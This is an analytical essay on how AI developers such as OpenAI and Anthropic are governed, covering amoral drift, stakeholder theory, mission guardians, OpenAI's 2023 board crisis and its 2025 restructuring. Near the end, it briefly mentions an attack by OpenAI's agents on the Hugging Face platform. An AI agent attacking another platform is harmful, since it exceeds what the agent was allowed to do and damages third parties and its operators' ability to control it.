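Hart and Zingales thought that public companies tend to shed their social commitments over time, which they called amoral drift. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, explains that this happens because people hold back from a harmful act only as far as they feel responsible for it, and a small shareholder in a large company rarely feels responsible for what it does.

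Suppose a manufacturer that does not pollute has 10 million shares, each worth $100. A takeover bidder plans to cut the company's costs by polluting a river, which would make the shares worth $120 but cost the people downstream $500 million. The bidder offers $110 for every share, and anyone who holds out will have to sell later for $105.

1. If one woman owned the whole company, she would gain $100 million by accepting. She would also know that the pollution was her doing. If she counted a dollar of harm to others as 25 cents of her own, the $500 million would weigh on her as $125 million, and she would refuse.
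2. Now give her only 100 shares. Selling earns her $500 to $1,000 more than holding out, whatever the other shareholders do. The chance that her 100 shares settle the outcome may be one in a million, so her part in the expected harm is about $500, which she counts as $125. She sells.
3. The other shareholders reason the same way. The bidder gets the company and pollutes the river, even if nearly every shareholder would have preferred a clean one.
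4. Directors elsewhere notice. A clean company whose shares would be worth more if it polluted is a target, and its directors could lose their jobs. They can protect themselves by polluting first.

Hart and Zingales argue that many directors believe they have a legal duty to maximise the value of the shares, so they may put this ahead of costs to others even when no takeover threatens.

Shareholders would probably vote the other way on the same question. Unlike her decision to sell, the woman's vote affects her own money only if it decides the result, and then she would be weighing $1,000 for herself against $500 million of harm to others. She could vote with her conscience at almost no cost. Shareholders' ethics therefore influence what the company does more through votes than through share sales.

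Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder who wants to prevent drift can write the commitment into the company's charter, issue shares with unequal votes or give the company an entrenched board like a charity's. Each remedy takes power away from ordinary shareholders.

The leading AI developers have already adopted some of these defences, so hostile takeovers of them are unlikely. When a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI in February 2025, Altman rejected the offer, and OpenAI had no large body of small shareholders for the group to approach instead. At Anthropic, even someone who bought every ordinary share wouldn't control the board.

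### Staff and suppliers with shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves from the wrong people. Both companies weakened their shareholders' control, but they also gave shares to their staff and to the technology companies that supply their computing power. Unlike ordinary shareholders, these groups, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders", can bring the company to a halt by leaving.

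An employee paid only a salary has reason to prefer a cautious employer, because she loses her job if the company fails and gains little if it does very well. If she owns shares, she gets a large part of the gain. An AI researcher who can easily find another job also loses less if the company fails.

OpenAI's staff had a lot of money at stake when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Investors were pulling out of deals to buy shares from employees, and some considered valuing the company's shares at zero. Large numbers of staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI and its main supplier of computing power, which promised them all jobs. Altman returned, and in February 2024 the venture firm Thrive Capital bought employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

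The argument is convincing about power, because OpenAI's nonprofit board had no shareholders to answer to and still gave way within days to people who had no vote. It is less convincing about their motives. The chapter offers its account of the episode as speculation, and some of the staff may have trusted Altman more than they trusted the board. Motive matters for other companies because researchers who worried more about safety than about their shares could use the same threat to stop a release.

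At Anthropic, the argument applies more clearly to suppliers. The company has promised to spend $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services and $111 billion on Google's, however much it uses, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Its cloud agreements come to about $450 billion over seven to ten years. Those bills give any board, whoever elected it, a strong reason to keep selling new models. But the money Anthropic held in June 2026 would have covered two to three years of payments if they were spread evenly, so its directors could afford to delay a model for some months.

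The chapter appeared when both companies were private, and it called the threat from traditional shareholders "virtually nonexistent". Anthropic has since listed, and its share price may influence the company through its staff, who can see every day how a delayed release affects the value of their shares. The argument also doesn't apply to Meta or SpaceX, where nobody set out to protect the board from owners.

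The chapter considers paying staff in ways that reward safety. A company could grant them more shares after three years if it met its safety goals, and fewer if there had been accidents. Someone would have to measure safety, and a board that had itself drifted away from safety would be a poor judge, so the chapter suggests an outside body such as Anthropic's trust. The harder problem is that some dangers may take decades to appear. Rare disasters are also difficult to catch this way, because if a release carries a 1% risk of disaster, the staff who pushed for it will collect their full reward 99 times out of 100.

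Developers could also borrow from investors who care about the mission, and so pay staff and suppliers more in cash and less in shares. Legal scholars have proposed bonds that the company needn't repay if it meets its social goals, and low-interest loans that turn into shares if it abandons them. Both would make dropping those goals expensive for existing shareholders. But it would be difficult to find enough lenders willing to accept a lower return for the sake of safety. OpenAI stopped relying on donations because they couldn't cover the cost of its research. The chapter concludes that citizens who think AI seriously threatens society shouldn't leave the problem to private arrangements.

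## What it means for a board to answer to stakeholders

Hart and Zingales wanted companies to follow their shareholders' ethical views as well as their financial interests. Stakeholder theorists go further and ask directors to weigh the interests of everyone the company affects, whatever the shareholders think. These theorists disagree about whose interests count and why, and few of them would give stakeholders any power over the board.

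### Where the idea comes from

In the early United States, a business needed its own charter from the state to become a company, and legislators granted charters mainly to businesses that served the public. *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2021) reports that before 1800 more than 75% of charters went to public services such as water supply, turnpikes and canals, and only 4% went to manufacturing, farming or trading firms. Later laws let any business incorporate, and by the early 1920s most people accepted that a company's main purpose was to make money for its shareholders.

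R. Edward Freeman's 1984 book *Strategic Management* revived the broader view as advice to managers. He told them to consider any group or individual who can affect what the organisation achieves or is affected by it. An AI developer's cloud supplier fits both descriptions, because it depends on the developer's payments and could shut the developer down. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster using the developer's model fits only the second, because she has no power over the company. A manager who cares only about profit has good reason to look after the supplier but little reason to look after the pensioner.

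Bebchuk and Tallarita of Harvard Law School therefore distinguish between two doctrines. Under "enlightened shareholder value", directors treat stakeholders well only as far as this helps shareholders in the long run. Bebchuk and Tallarita think this is just shareholder value under another name. Under the "pluralistic" version, stakeholders' welfare counts for its own sake, so directors should protect the pensioner even when it costs shareholders money.

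The legal scholars Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout offered a different justification in 1999. They described a company as a team of shareholders, staff, lenders and others who all contribute to what it produces. Each member worries that the others will grab the proceeds, so the team hands control to a board of neutral referees, whom Blair and Stout called "mediating hierarchs". Suppose a developer has $10 billion to divide. Its staff will leave unless they get $3 billion, and its investors will stop funding it unless they get $4 billion. The board has to pay those amounts to keep the team together, but it can divide the other $3 billion as it sees fit. Blair and Stout opposed any fixed rule for dividing it.

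Their argument doesn't easily extend to the pensioner, who never joined the team and can't threaten to leave it. The economist Jean Tirole's 2001 paper, *Corporate Governance*, covers people like her. It defines corporate governance as the design of institutions that make managers internalise stakeholders' welfare, that is, treat other people's gains and losses as their own. Such managers would refuse the $20 billion release, although shareholders could expect to gain from it.

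Tirole's definition doesn't specify how to get managers to behave this way. A tax or a liability rule might do it without changing the board, and Tirole was wary of asking managers to serve many groups at once.

### Freedom, duty and power

People use "stakeholder governance" for arrangements that give stakeholders very different amounts of protection. Suppose a director of an AI developer believes a new model will help fraudsters and wants to delay its release while engineers fix the problem. The delay will cost the company $2 billion.

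If the law leaves directors free to consider stakeholders, a director who cares about fraud victims can vote for a delay that would protect them without worrying that a shareholder will win a lawsuit by arguing that she should have considered only profit. A colleague who doesn't care about fraud victims can vote against it just as safely. By the end of 2019, 32 American states had constituency statutes, most of which give directors this kind of freedom.

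If directors have a duty to consider stakeholders, her colleague has to weigh the victims' losses before he votes, but he can still decide that the losses matter less than the $2 billion and vote for immediate release. The directors of Anthropic and of OpenAI's commercial arm have this duty because both companies are public benefit corporations.

Bebchuk and Tallarita think that requiring directors to consider stakeholders adds little to allowing it. Courts don't second-guess directors' business decisions, and supporters of stakeholder governance generally don't want stakeholders to be able to sue. They also cite their study with Kobi Kastiel of more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms in states with constituency statutes. The companies' leaders negotiated gains for shareholders and themselves, but they almost never got the buyer to accept limits on layoffs. It made no difference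 whether the law allowed or required them to consider stakeholders.

Colin Mayer, a professor at Oxford, and Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, think a duty to stakeholders could work without lawsuits because directors would gradually come to see serving them as part of the job. That may take longer than the period the sales study covered. But Kastiel and his co-authors looked separately at the most recent sales, from years when executives were talking a great deal about stakeholders, and found no improvement. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes a political backlash since then that has led many companies to retreat from their social commitments.

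Stakeholders have power over a company only if they can appoint or remove its directors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein give the examples of worker cooperatives, credit unions (whose customers choose the board) and agricultural cooperatives (which belong to the farmers who supply them). Some European countries require large companies to give workers seats on the board. If fraud victims could vote out a director who ignored them, the director would have a personal reason to take their losses seriously.

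### How a board can defend any decision

The main objection to a board that serves everyone begins with the difficulty of comparing its choices. Directors who serve shareholders can ask which of two choices would make the shares more valuable, but a board that serves everyone has to decide how much a user's convenience counts against a stranger's safety, without a market price for that tradeoff.

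Boards also have to decide who counts as a stakeholder. Bebchuk and Tallarita ask whether a company that moves a factory should consider the people who will get jobs at the new site as well as those who lose them at the old one, and whether it matters if the new site is overseas. An AI developer faces the same question about a model that puts translators out of work but offers cheap translation to people who could never afford a translator.

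Suppose a board is considering three ways to release a model. It scores each option from 0 to 10 for each stakeholder group, where 10 is best.

| | Investors | Users | Staff | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release it to everyone now | 9 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Release it in six months, after more tests | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Release it only to vetted businesses | 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Investors and staff prefer immediate release. Users prefer a six-month delay for a more reliable model, and the public is safest if only vetted businesses get access. If the directors count every group equally, the delay wins with 24 points, against 23 for immediate release and 22 for restricted release. Immediate release wins if they count investors twice, and restricted release wins if they count the public twice.

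The directors can change the result without changing the weights. A director who thinks the safety team has exaggerated the danger could give immediate release a 3 for the public instead of a 1, and that option would then win with 25 points. It would be hard to show that the 3 was a dishonest guess.

A board that answers to stakeholders can name a group that benefits from any decision it makes. Tirole gave the example of a manager who wants to build an empire and justifies a costly takeover by claiming it will save a few jobs at the company he is buying.

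This would matter little if directors reliably used their discretion well. Mayer replied to Bebchuk and Tallarita that people in charge often have to make hard choices without clear answers. They agree, and say they reject stakeholder governance because of directors' incentives, not because interests are hard to weigh. At most companies, shareholders elect the directors and can replace them, and directors receive their pay largely in shares. Such directors have strong reason to choose immediate release and to mention the staff's 7 when someone complains.

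Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that weakening shareholders' votes does nothing to make directors care about stakeholders, and gives directors more room to serve their own interests. For example, directors selling a company might favour the bidder who promises to keep them on over the one who offers the most money. The bidder they favour might treat the staff better, or it might sack half of them.

A company could pay its leaders to look after stakeholders, but bonuses can draw people away from tasks that are hard to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, for example, the teachers will spend more time preparing pupils for tests and less time encouraging their curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus in such a job. Alternatively, the employer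 can give the tasks that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure to different people.

An AI developer can measure its revenue but not the frauds and disasters its precautions prevented, so executive bonuses tied to revenue would draw effort away from safety. Bonuses tied to the number of safety tests would produce more tests, though perhaps not better ones. Bebchuk and Tallarita add that executives would influence the choice of targets and could pick ones they expected to meet anyway.

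Holmström and Milgrom's argument is just as much a problem for companies that serve shareholders. A share price measures profit far better than it measures harm to strangers, so paying executives in shares has the same effect as the revenue bonus. On this argument, whoever elects the board, the people who judge whether a model is safe shouldn't earn more when it sells well.

An ordinary board could defend all three releases too, so the claim that a stakeholder board could defend any decision is also less damaging than it looks. An ordinary board's directors could say that a delay protects the company's reputation, or that a restricted release avoids lawsuits, and Delaware's courts would normally accept either explanation. But shareholders who disagreed could vote the directors out without having to prove that the decision was wrong. The public can't vote directors out, even with better measurement.

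### The Business Roundtable's promise

On 19 August 2019, nearly 200 chief executives of large American companies promised to deliver long-term value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The Business Roundtable, the association that published their statement, had said in 1997 that directors' paramount duty was to shareholders. The Wall Street Journal called the new statement a "major philosophical shift". The signatories received more credit for considering stakeholders, but the statement did not give stakeholders any votes.

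Bebchuk and Tallarita contacted 173 of the companies to ask who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that gave a clear answer, 47 said the chief executive had approved it and the board had not. Boards normally vote on major changes to a company, so Bebchuk and Tallarita inferred that the chief executives didn't expect to change much.

Joshua Bolten, the president of the Business Roundtable, replied that most of the signatories thought they were already running their companies this way and had no need to ask their boards. Bebchuk and Tallarita took this as confirmation. The Roundtable gives a similar account on its website but says the executives also signed to challenge themselves to do more.

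In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) then looked for signs of change in the companies' own records. They followed 128 public companies for two years and collected more than 600 documents. They paid particular attention to governance guidelines, which boards typically approve and which usually state whom the directors serve.

During those two years, 105 of the companies updated their guidelines. Only nine changed what they said about the company's purpose, and 57 kept wording that puts shareholders first. Apple updated its guidelines on the first anniversary of the statement and kept a sentence about the long-term interests of shareholders.

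Shareholders submitted more than 40 proposals to 26 of the 128 companies about how they were carrying out the promise. All 26 opposed the proposals, and none accepted that signing required it to change anything. Bebchuk and Tallarita found no company that tied directors' pay to a goal for stakeholders, and they concluded that the statement was mostly for show.

These documents are better evidence of what the companies meant to commit to than of how they treated people. A company could raise wages or test its products more carefully without rewriting its guidelines. Lawyers may also have kept the old wording because Delaware law expects directors to put shareholders first. Nearly three quarters of the companies in the earlier survey gave no clear answer about who had approved the signature, although Bebchuk and Tallarita saw no reason to think their answers would have differed from those of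 the other companies.

Dammann and Lawrence (2024) found that signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Signatories also had better scores from the data company Refinitiv on matters such as human rights, emissions and the treatment of employees.

Both results fit Bolten's explanation that companies that already behaved well were more willing to sign, and neither shows that signing made a company behave better. Leaving Russia may also have been good for shareholders, if staying would have driven away customers.

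Some supporters of stakeholder governance stand to benefit from it. In *Professor Bebchuk's Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020), the law firm Wachtell Lipton, which advises company boards, described a pressing need to abandon shareholder primacy. According to Bebchuk and Tallarita, Martin Lipton, one of the firm's founders, had argued for decades that directors should be able to reject takeovers for the sake of staff and local communities. He had also proposed five-year terms for directors, arguing that other stakeholders would benefit. Such rules would protect directors and might also protect workers.

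Bebchuk and Tallarita fear that people who trust companies to look after them will put less pressure on governments to protect them. They would rather protect stakeholders through measures such as labour laws and carbon taxes. McDonnell and Rozenshtein similarly warn that regulators may be reassured by an AI developer's unusual board and supervise the developer less than they should.

The Roundtable study is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Shareholders at the companies that signed could still replace directors who took the promise further than they wanted. At OpenAI and Anthropic, ordinary investors can't replace a majority of the board, so directors are freer to keep such a promise, but also freer to neglect the company.

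### Ways to hold such a board to account

One remedy is to give the board a narrower job. For example, a developer's charter could bar it from releasing a model until an outside laboratory has confirmed that the model gives no useful help with making biological weapons. Outsiders could check whether the directors had followed the rule, and the directors couldn't excuse a breach by pointing to the benefits for users.

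Anthropic's commitment to the long-term good of humanity is much broader, so its directors could defend any of the three releases under it. McDonnell and Rozenshtein similarly complain that managers of benefit corporations can use the public as a pretext while they pursue profit.

A narrow rule protects people only against the dangers its drafters thought of. The rule about biological weapons would not protect the pensioner. It could also keep a very useful model off the market because of a small risk, and the board would have no discretion to weigh the benefit against the risk.

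Another remedy is to require the directors to publish their scores before each release and have an independent auditor check whether the public's score rested on proper tests. This would partly answer Bebchuk and Tallarita, who argue that outsiders know too little about a company to tell whether its directors are balancing interests in good faith.

An auditor could show that a score of 3 should have been a 1, but couldn't say how much the public's safety should count against the investors' profits. Someone also has to act on a bad report. Customers might leave, staff might resign and a regulator might step in, but nobody outside the company could remove the directors because of it.

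Judges could decide whether directors had weighed everyone's interests correctly. Bebchuk and Tallarita expected this to bring frequent lawsuits and give courts a key role in deciding how companies treat stakeholders. They doubted that even supporters of stakeholder governance would want that.

The most direct remedy is to give stakeholders votes. Suppose investors, users, staff and the public each choose one director, and the board has to decide between releasing a model now and waiting six months. If the directors for investors and staff vote to release it and the other two vote to wait, the board is deadlocked, which is a problem Bebchuk and Tallarita warn of. If one group gets enough seats to break the tie, the others can lose every vote.

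Another question is how a company would hold elections for directors who represent stakeholders. A developer knows who its staff are and could easily organise a ballot for them. But staff at OpenAI and Anthropic own shares, so the director they elect might side with investors. Users come and go every day, and some use a model through another company's product without knowing who made it. The public includes everyone a model might harm, most of whom have never dealt with the developer.

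McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that AI safety organisations or the government could choose directors on the public's behalf. They would give the government only one or a few seats, because they don't want regulators to run the company. A director with one vote out of seven couldn't stop a release, but she would see the test results and hear the arguments, so regulators would learn more than they can from outside. Voters can at least replace a government that appoints bad directors, but they can't vote out the leaders of a safety organisation, which might also depend on donors with their own views about AI.

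The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust each choose enough directors to outvote any others. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe both bodies as self-perpetuating, which means their members choose their own successors. The public can't replace those members if they neglect its interests.

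## Guardians whom investors cannot remove: Ben and Jerry's and OpenAI

Founders who appoint a mission guardian hope to protect people who have no vote in the company and whom its shareholders have little financial reason to protect. Investors put up the money, and the guardians, or the directors they choose, decide how much profit to give up for everyone else's sake.

The guardians themselves answer to hardly anyone. A fund manager who does badly loses clients and a politician loses votes, but guardians who choose their own successors face neither risk. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, therefore call them "agents without principals". Jesse Fried is a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter is a doctoral candidate there. They know of only three companies that have taken money from profit-seeking investors and then let guardians with a sharply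 conflicting mission override them: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. (A trust also controls the clothing company Patagonia, but Patagonia has no outside investors to override.)

Anthropic's shareholders can end its trust's powers if a large enough majority agrees. Investors in Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had no such override.

### Too little or too much

Suppose a guardian has to decide whether a developer should hold back a model that would earn $2 billion but would also help fraudsters. She owns no shares, so she earns nothing whether she releases the model or blocks it, and the people she would protect by blocking it will never know. The founders, the investors and the staff who own shares all want the release, and the company may need more money from those investors next year. Fried and Reiter say critics of guardians usually predict that she will give in, and so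 think guardians do too little.

Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much. The manager who kept a tenth of her company lost ten cents of every dollar she wasted, but a guardian with no shares loses no money when the company does. In Jensen and Meckling's model, she would therefore block the $2 billion release for any reason that mattered to her at all, including a mistaken fear or a political cause unrelated to AI, and the investors could not vote her out.

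Giving up profit is part of a guardian's job, so harm to investors doesn't by itself show that guardians have failed. Fried and Reiter look for "double trouble", where guardians harm investors and also set back the mission as the guardians themselves understand it. People can apply this test without agreeing on how cautious the guardians should have been. Without it, a critic could fault any guardian, for doing too much if she blocks a release and too little if she allows it.

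### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben and Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. By 1999 its shares had fallen by nearly half from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the whole company. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to share power. It appointed the chief executive and controlled the finances and daily operations. A board of eleven oversaw the company's social mission, its charitable giving and the integrity of its brand, and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that damaged the brand. Unilever chose two of the eleven. The other nine filled their own seats, and only they could remove one of the nine.

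This arrangement worked without a public quarrel for about 20 years. In 2008, according to the board, Unilever dropped a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, after the directors objected that the closure would devastate the local economy. If the account is right, the directors protected a town's workers, which Bebchuk and Tallarita found that ordinary boards almost never do.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. The independent directors, under their chair Anuradha Mittal, objected to sales in the territories Israel has occupied since 1967. Israeli law forbids a business to discriminate between customers by location, so Zinger could not stop selling there and continue elsewhere in the country. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed,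 added a line to the announcement saying that the company would stay in Israel through a different arrangement. The board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position.

At least half a dozen American states told their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever shares. Zinger, who was about to lose his licence, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the rights he needed to run the Israeli business himself, including the brand's Hebrew name. He could now sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territories indefinitely.

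Fried and Reiter call this double trouble, because the directors had wanted to end those sales and instead made them permanent. Their evidence for the size of the harm to investors is weaker. They report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value in a very short period, but Unilever also published disappointing results around then, and the headline of the article they cite blames rising commodity prices. Unilever's chief executive later announced his retirement, which another headline they cite links to a failed deal with the drugmaker GSK. Fried also has a connection to the subject, having given expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes.

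The directors sued Unilever in July 2022. In the settlement, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million over two years to human rights groups that Mittal would select with Unilever's consent. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers or on direct help for them. Fried and Reiter see these commitments as evidence that guardians can extract money for their favourite causes, though the directors might have seen them as part of their mission. The two sides were soon back in court over whether Unilever was keeping its promises.

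Unilever couldn't dismiss the directors, but it ran the business and held the money. It gave away the Israeli operation in dispute and cut off funding to the Ben & Jerry's charitable foundation. It also refused to approve the charities Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found that refusal reasonable. In late 2025 it spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new parent imposed a retroactive nine-year limit on directors' terms, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. Early in 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes, so it isn't settled whether a parent can lawfully remove guardians this way.

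### How a nonprofit came to control OpenAI

Unlike Ben & Jerry's guardians, who had power over a brand, OpenAI's had power over the whole company. Musk, Altman and others set up OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory that would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its directors, like those of most nonprofits, chose their own replacements.

In 2019 OpenAI's board moved its staff and operating business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. The nonprofit's directors kept full control of the subsidiary, but the mission no longer included the phrase about financial return. Investors received a written warning that they might lose their entire investment, that the subsidiary's duty to the mission came before profit, and that they should think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft later committed up to $13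 billion and held 49% of the subsidiary.

OpenAI also limited how much investors and employees could earn to a multiple of what they had put in, with anything above the limit going to the nonprofit. This was supposed to weaken the profit motive, but Weiss points out that a cap also makes shareholders less willing to wait. Say an investor can earn at most $20 billion and could sell her stake today for $16 billion. A slower and safer strategy would make the stake worth either $10 billion or $40 billion, with equal odds. Without the cap, she can expect $25 billion from waiting, so she should support the slower strategy. The cap lowers that to $15 billion, so she should oppose it.

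### Five days in November 2023

On the morning of 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Altman was the chief executive and Greg Brockman, another founder, was the chair. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders: Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. At noon Altman learned on a video call that he had lost his job and his board seat. Brockman resigned in protest. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

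No shareholder could vote against this decision, and the directors didn't need anyone's permission to make it. They resisted pressure for several days from three groups that had no formal say.

- Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice. It publicly reaffirmed its partnership with OpenAI and privately pressed for Altman's return. After the board appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, Microsoft said that Altman and Brockman would join it to run a new AI research team.
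- Thrive Capital and other investors campaigned to bring Altman back.
- About 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter on 20 November saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had helped to remove him.

OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave because Microsoft had the money and computing power for them to continue their work there, and Microsoft could offer to hire them because they were willing to go. Investors who might have paid for replacements also sided with the staff and Microsoft.

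During the dispute Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. In principle that director was right, since the nonprofit owed its duty to humanity and had no obligation to preserve a subsidiary. But if the directors had held firm, they would have controlled about 70 people, while the other 700 built similar models at Microsoft under a board elected by shareholders. Even a director who cared only about the public therefore had good reason to back down.

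By 22 November the board had agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive. Every director except D'Angelo was to leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### What the episode can and cannot show

The 2023 episode is good evidence that a legal right to dismiss a chief executive may be of little use when staff, suppliers and funders all back him. If a board elected by investors had controlled OpenAI instead of a nonprofit, Altman would probably still have ended up as chief executive, and he might never have lost the job.

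The episode supports both the view that guardians do too much and the view that they do too little. Fried and Reiter think the directors did too much, came close to wiping out the investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Those who expect guardians to do too little can point out that the directors gave in within a week and changed very little.

The evidence that OpenAI became less safe is thinner. Fried and Reiter point out that Sutskever and Murati, who reportedly cared more about safety than most of their colleagues, eventually left to start competing companies. They might have left anyway. Both had also signed the letter demanding Altman's return, so it is hard to treat them simply as allies of the ousted board. If they took their caution to their new companies, the public might be no worse off even if OpenAI became less safe. The investors were at risk for a few days but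 suffered no lasting harm. Three months later, Thrive bought shares at a much higher valuation.

We also don't know whether the directors acted to protect humanity. Press reports described worries that Altman was moving too fast commercially, and the directors learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward. But the board's public complaint was about honesty. Former directors testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected in May 2026, that Altman had misled them, according to Fortune (2026). An ordinary board might also dismiss a chief executive it couldn't trust. To that extent, we learn less from the episode about guardians in particular than about how any board copes with a popular leader.

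Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to investors would have let things go so far. This is plausible because such directors would probably have consulted the largest investor first, instead of telling it a few minutes before acting. The directors' mistake may have been as much in how they carried out the dismissal as in what they wanted. Toner and McCauley drew a more general lesson, arguing in The Economist in May 2024 that AI companies must not govern themselves.

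### The attorneys general step in

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold a large stake but no longer have control. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had made some of its funding conditional on OpenAI becoming an ordinary for-profit company without a cap on returns. People who think guardians do too little have stronger evidence in this plan than in the events of 2023, because the guardians would have given up their own power, partly to satisfy an investor.

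State officials stopped OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control. A nonprofit has beneficiaries instead of shareholders, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents those beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", so Kathy Jennings, whom only Delaware's voters elect, was acting for people everywhere. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in his state. In April 2025, campaigners including three Nobel laureates urged both officials to block the plan. In May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and the restructuring went ahead on those terms in October without objection from either attorney general.

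OpenAI had to accept conditions, most of which are in its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the California Department of Justice. The main ones concern the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, and its power over OpenAI Group.

| Decision | What the Foundation can do | Limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing directors | Appoint every director of OpenAI Group and remove any of them | Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can also remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months |
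| Releasing a model | Halt it through its Safety and Security Committee, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds | The committee depends on the company for information |
| Changing the mission, merging, or selling major assets | Refuse consent | California's attorney general must have 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of mission or control |
| Giving up control | Decide alone whether to surrender the special shares that carry its powers | The same notice applies if control changes |

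The investors' power to remove directors is weaker than it looks. When the restructuring took effect, Microsoft owned 27% of the company and other investors and staff owned 47%, so Microsoft held more than a third of the shares not owned by the Foundation. If votes followed shares, the others could not have reached the two-thirds needed to remove a director without Microsoft, though later share sales may have changed that. Even if investors removed a director, the Foundation could immediately choose the replacement, so Fried and Reiter expect investors to gain little from removing anyone.

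The Foundation's power over asset sales closes the loophole that Unilever used against Ben & Jerry's. OpenAI's managers would need the Foundation's approval to sell a large part of the business, so they could not use such a sale to escape its wishes. They could still sell assets too small to count as material.

### Deciding on safety alone

On safety and security, the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits all of humanity. They may not take shareholders' financial interests into account, "or any other interest".

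This could make a difference to the board that scored three ways of releasing a model. A director who thought the safety team was exaggerating could make immediate release win by raising the public's score from 1 to 3. If the board counted only the scores for users and the public, immediate release would get 9 points even with the raised score, against 13 for a six-month delay and 12 for a release to vetted businesses. A director could still fudge the scores, but she would have to fudge them much more to make immediate release win.

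The rule covers only decisions that count as safety or security matters. On everything else, the directors have the ordinary duties of a public benefit corporation's board. Fried and Reiter think the rule could reach very widely because so many AI projects raise safety questions. But a board could avoid the rule by treating a safety question as one about product design or pricing, and few outsiders would see the discussion.

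The safety committee's power to halt a release is easier to use than the power to fire a chief executive, because holding back one model for three months doesn't force 700 people to choose between the board and a leader they admire. The committee should also know more than the directors did in 2023. Its chair can attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and receives everything that board receives, plus any other safety information the directors receive. This access helps only if managers report bad news to the board.

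California's attorney general can meet senior people at OpenAI every quarter and the Foundation's strategy committee twice a year. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review a change of control or mission, and he can take disputes to a court in San Francisco. The agreement doesn't expressly let him forbid a change of control or mission, but he keeps his general powers over charities.

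Guardians at OpenAI therefore have something close to a principal, which those at Ben & Jerry's lacked. An attorney general can act if the Foundation neglects its mission but has no reason to act if it sacrifices investors needlessly, so this supervision mainly protects against guardians who do too little for the mission. Fried and Reiter add that attorneys general may lack the will, means or political influence to act even when the mission is neglected.

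California also has an economic interest in OpenAI. The agreement mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the company's promise to stay in California among the concessions Bonta won. An official who wants a company to stay may hesitate to act against it.

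### Two boards with mostly the same members

When the restructuring took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, all except Zico Kolter, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The attorneys general gave the Foundation a year to add a second director who would serve only on its board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano is an AI safety researcher and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust.

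Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards in October 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a web page by critics of the company. The page says this met only the minimum the agreement required, and suggests that Christiano's appointment was for show because it came during an uproar over an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. The timing is suggestive, but the motive for appointing him doesn't determine what he will do. His background makes him better placed than a banker to ask awkward questions about a model, but he can be outvoted by directors who also sit on the board of the company he is supposed to oversee.

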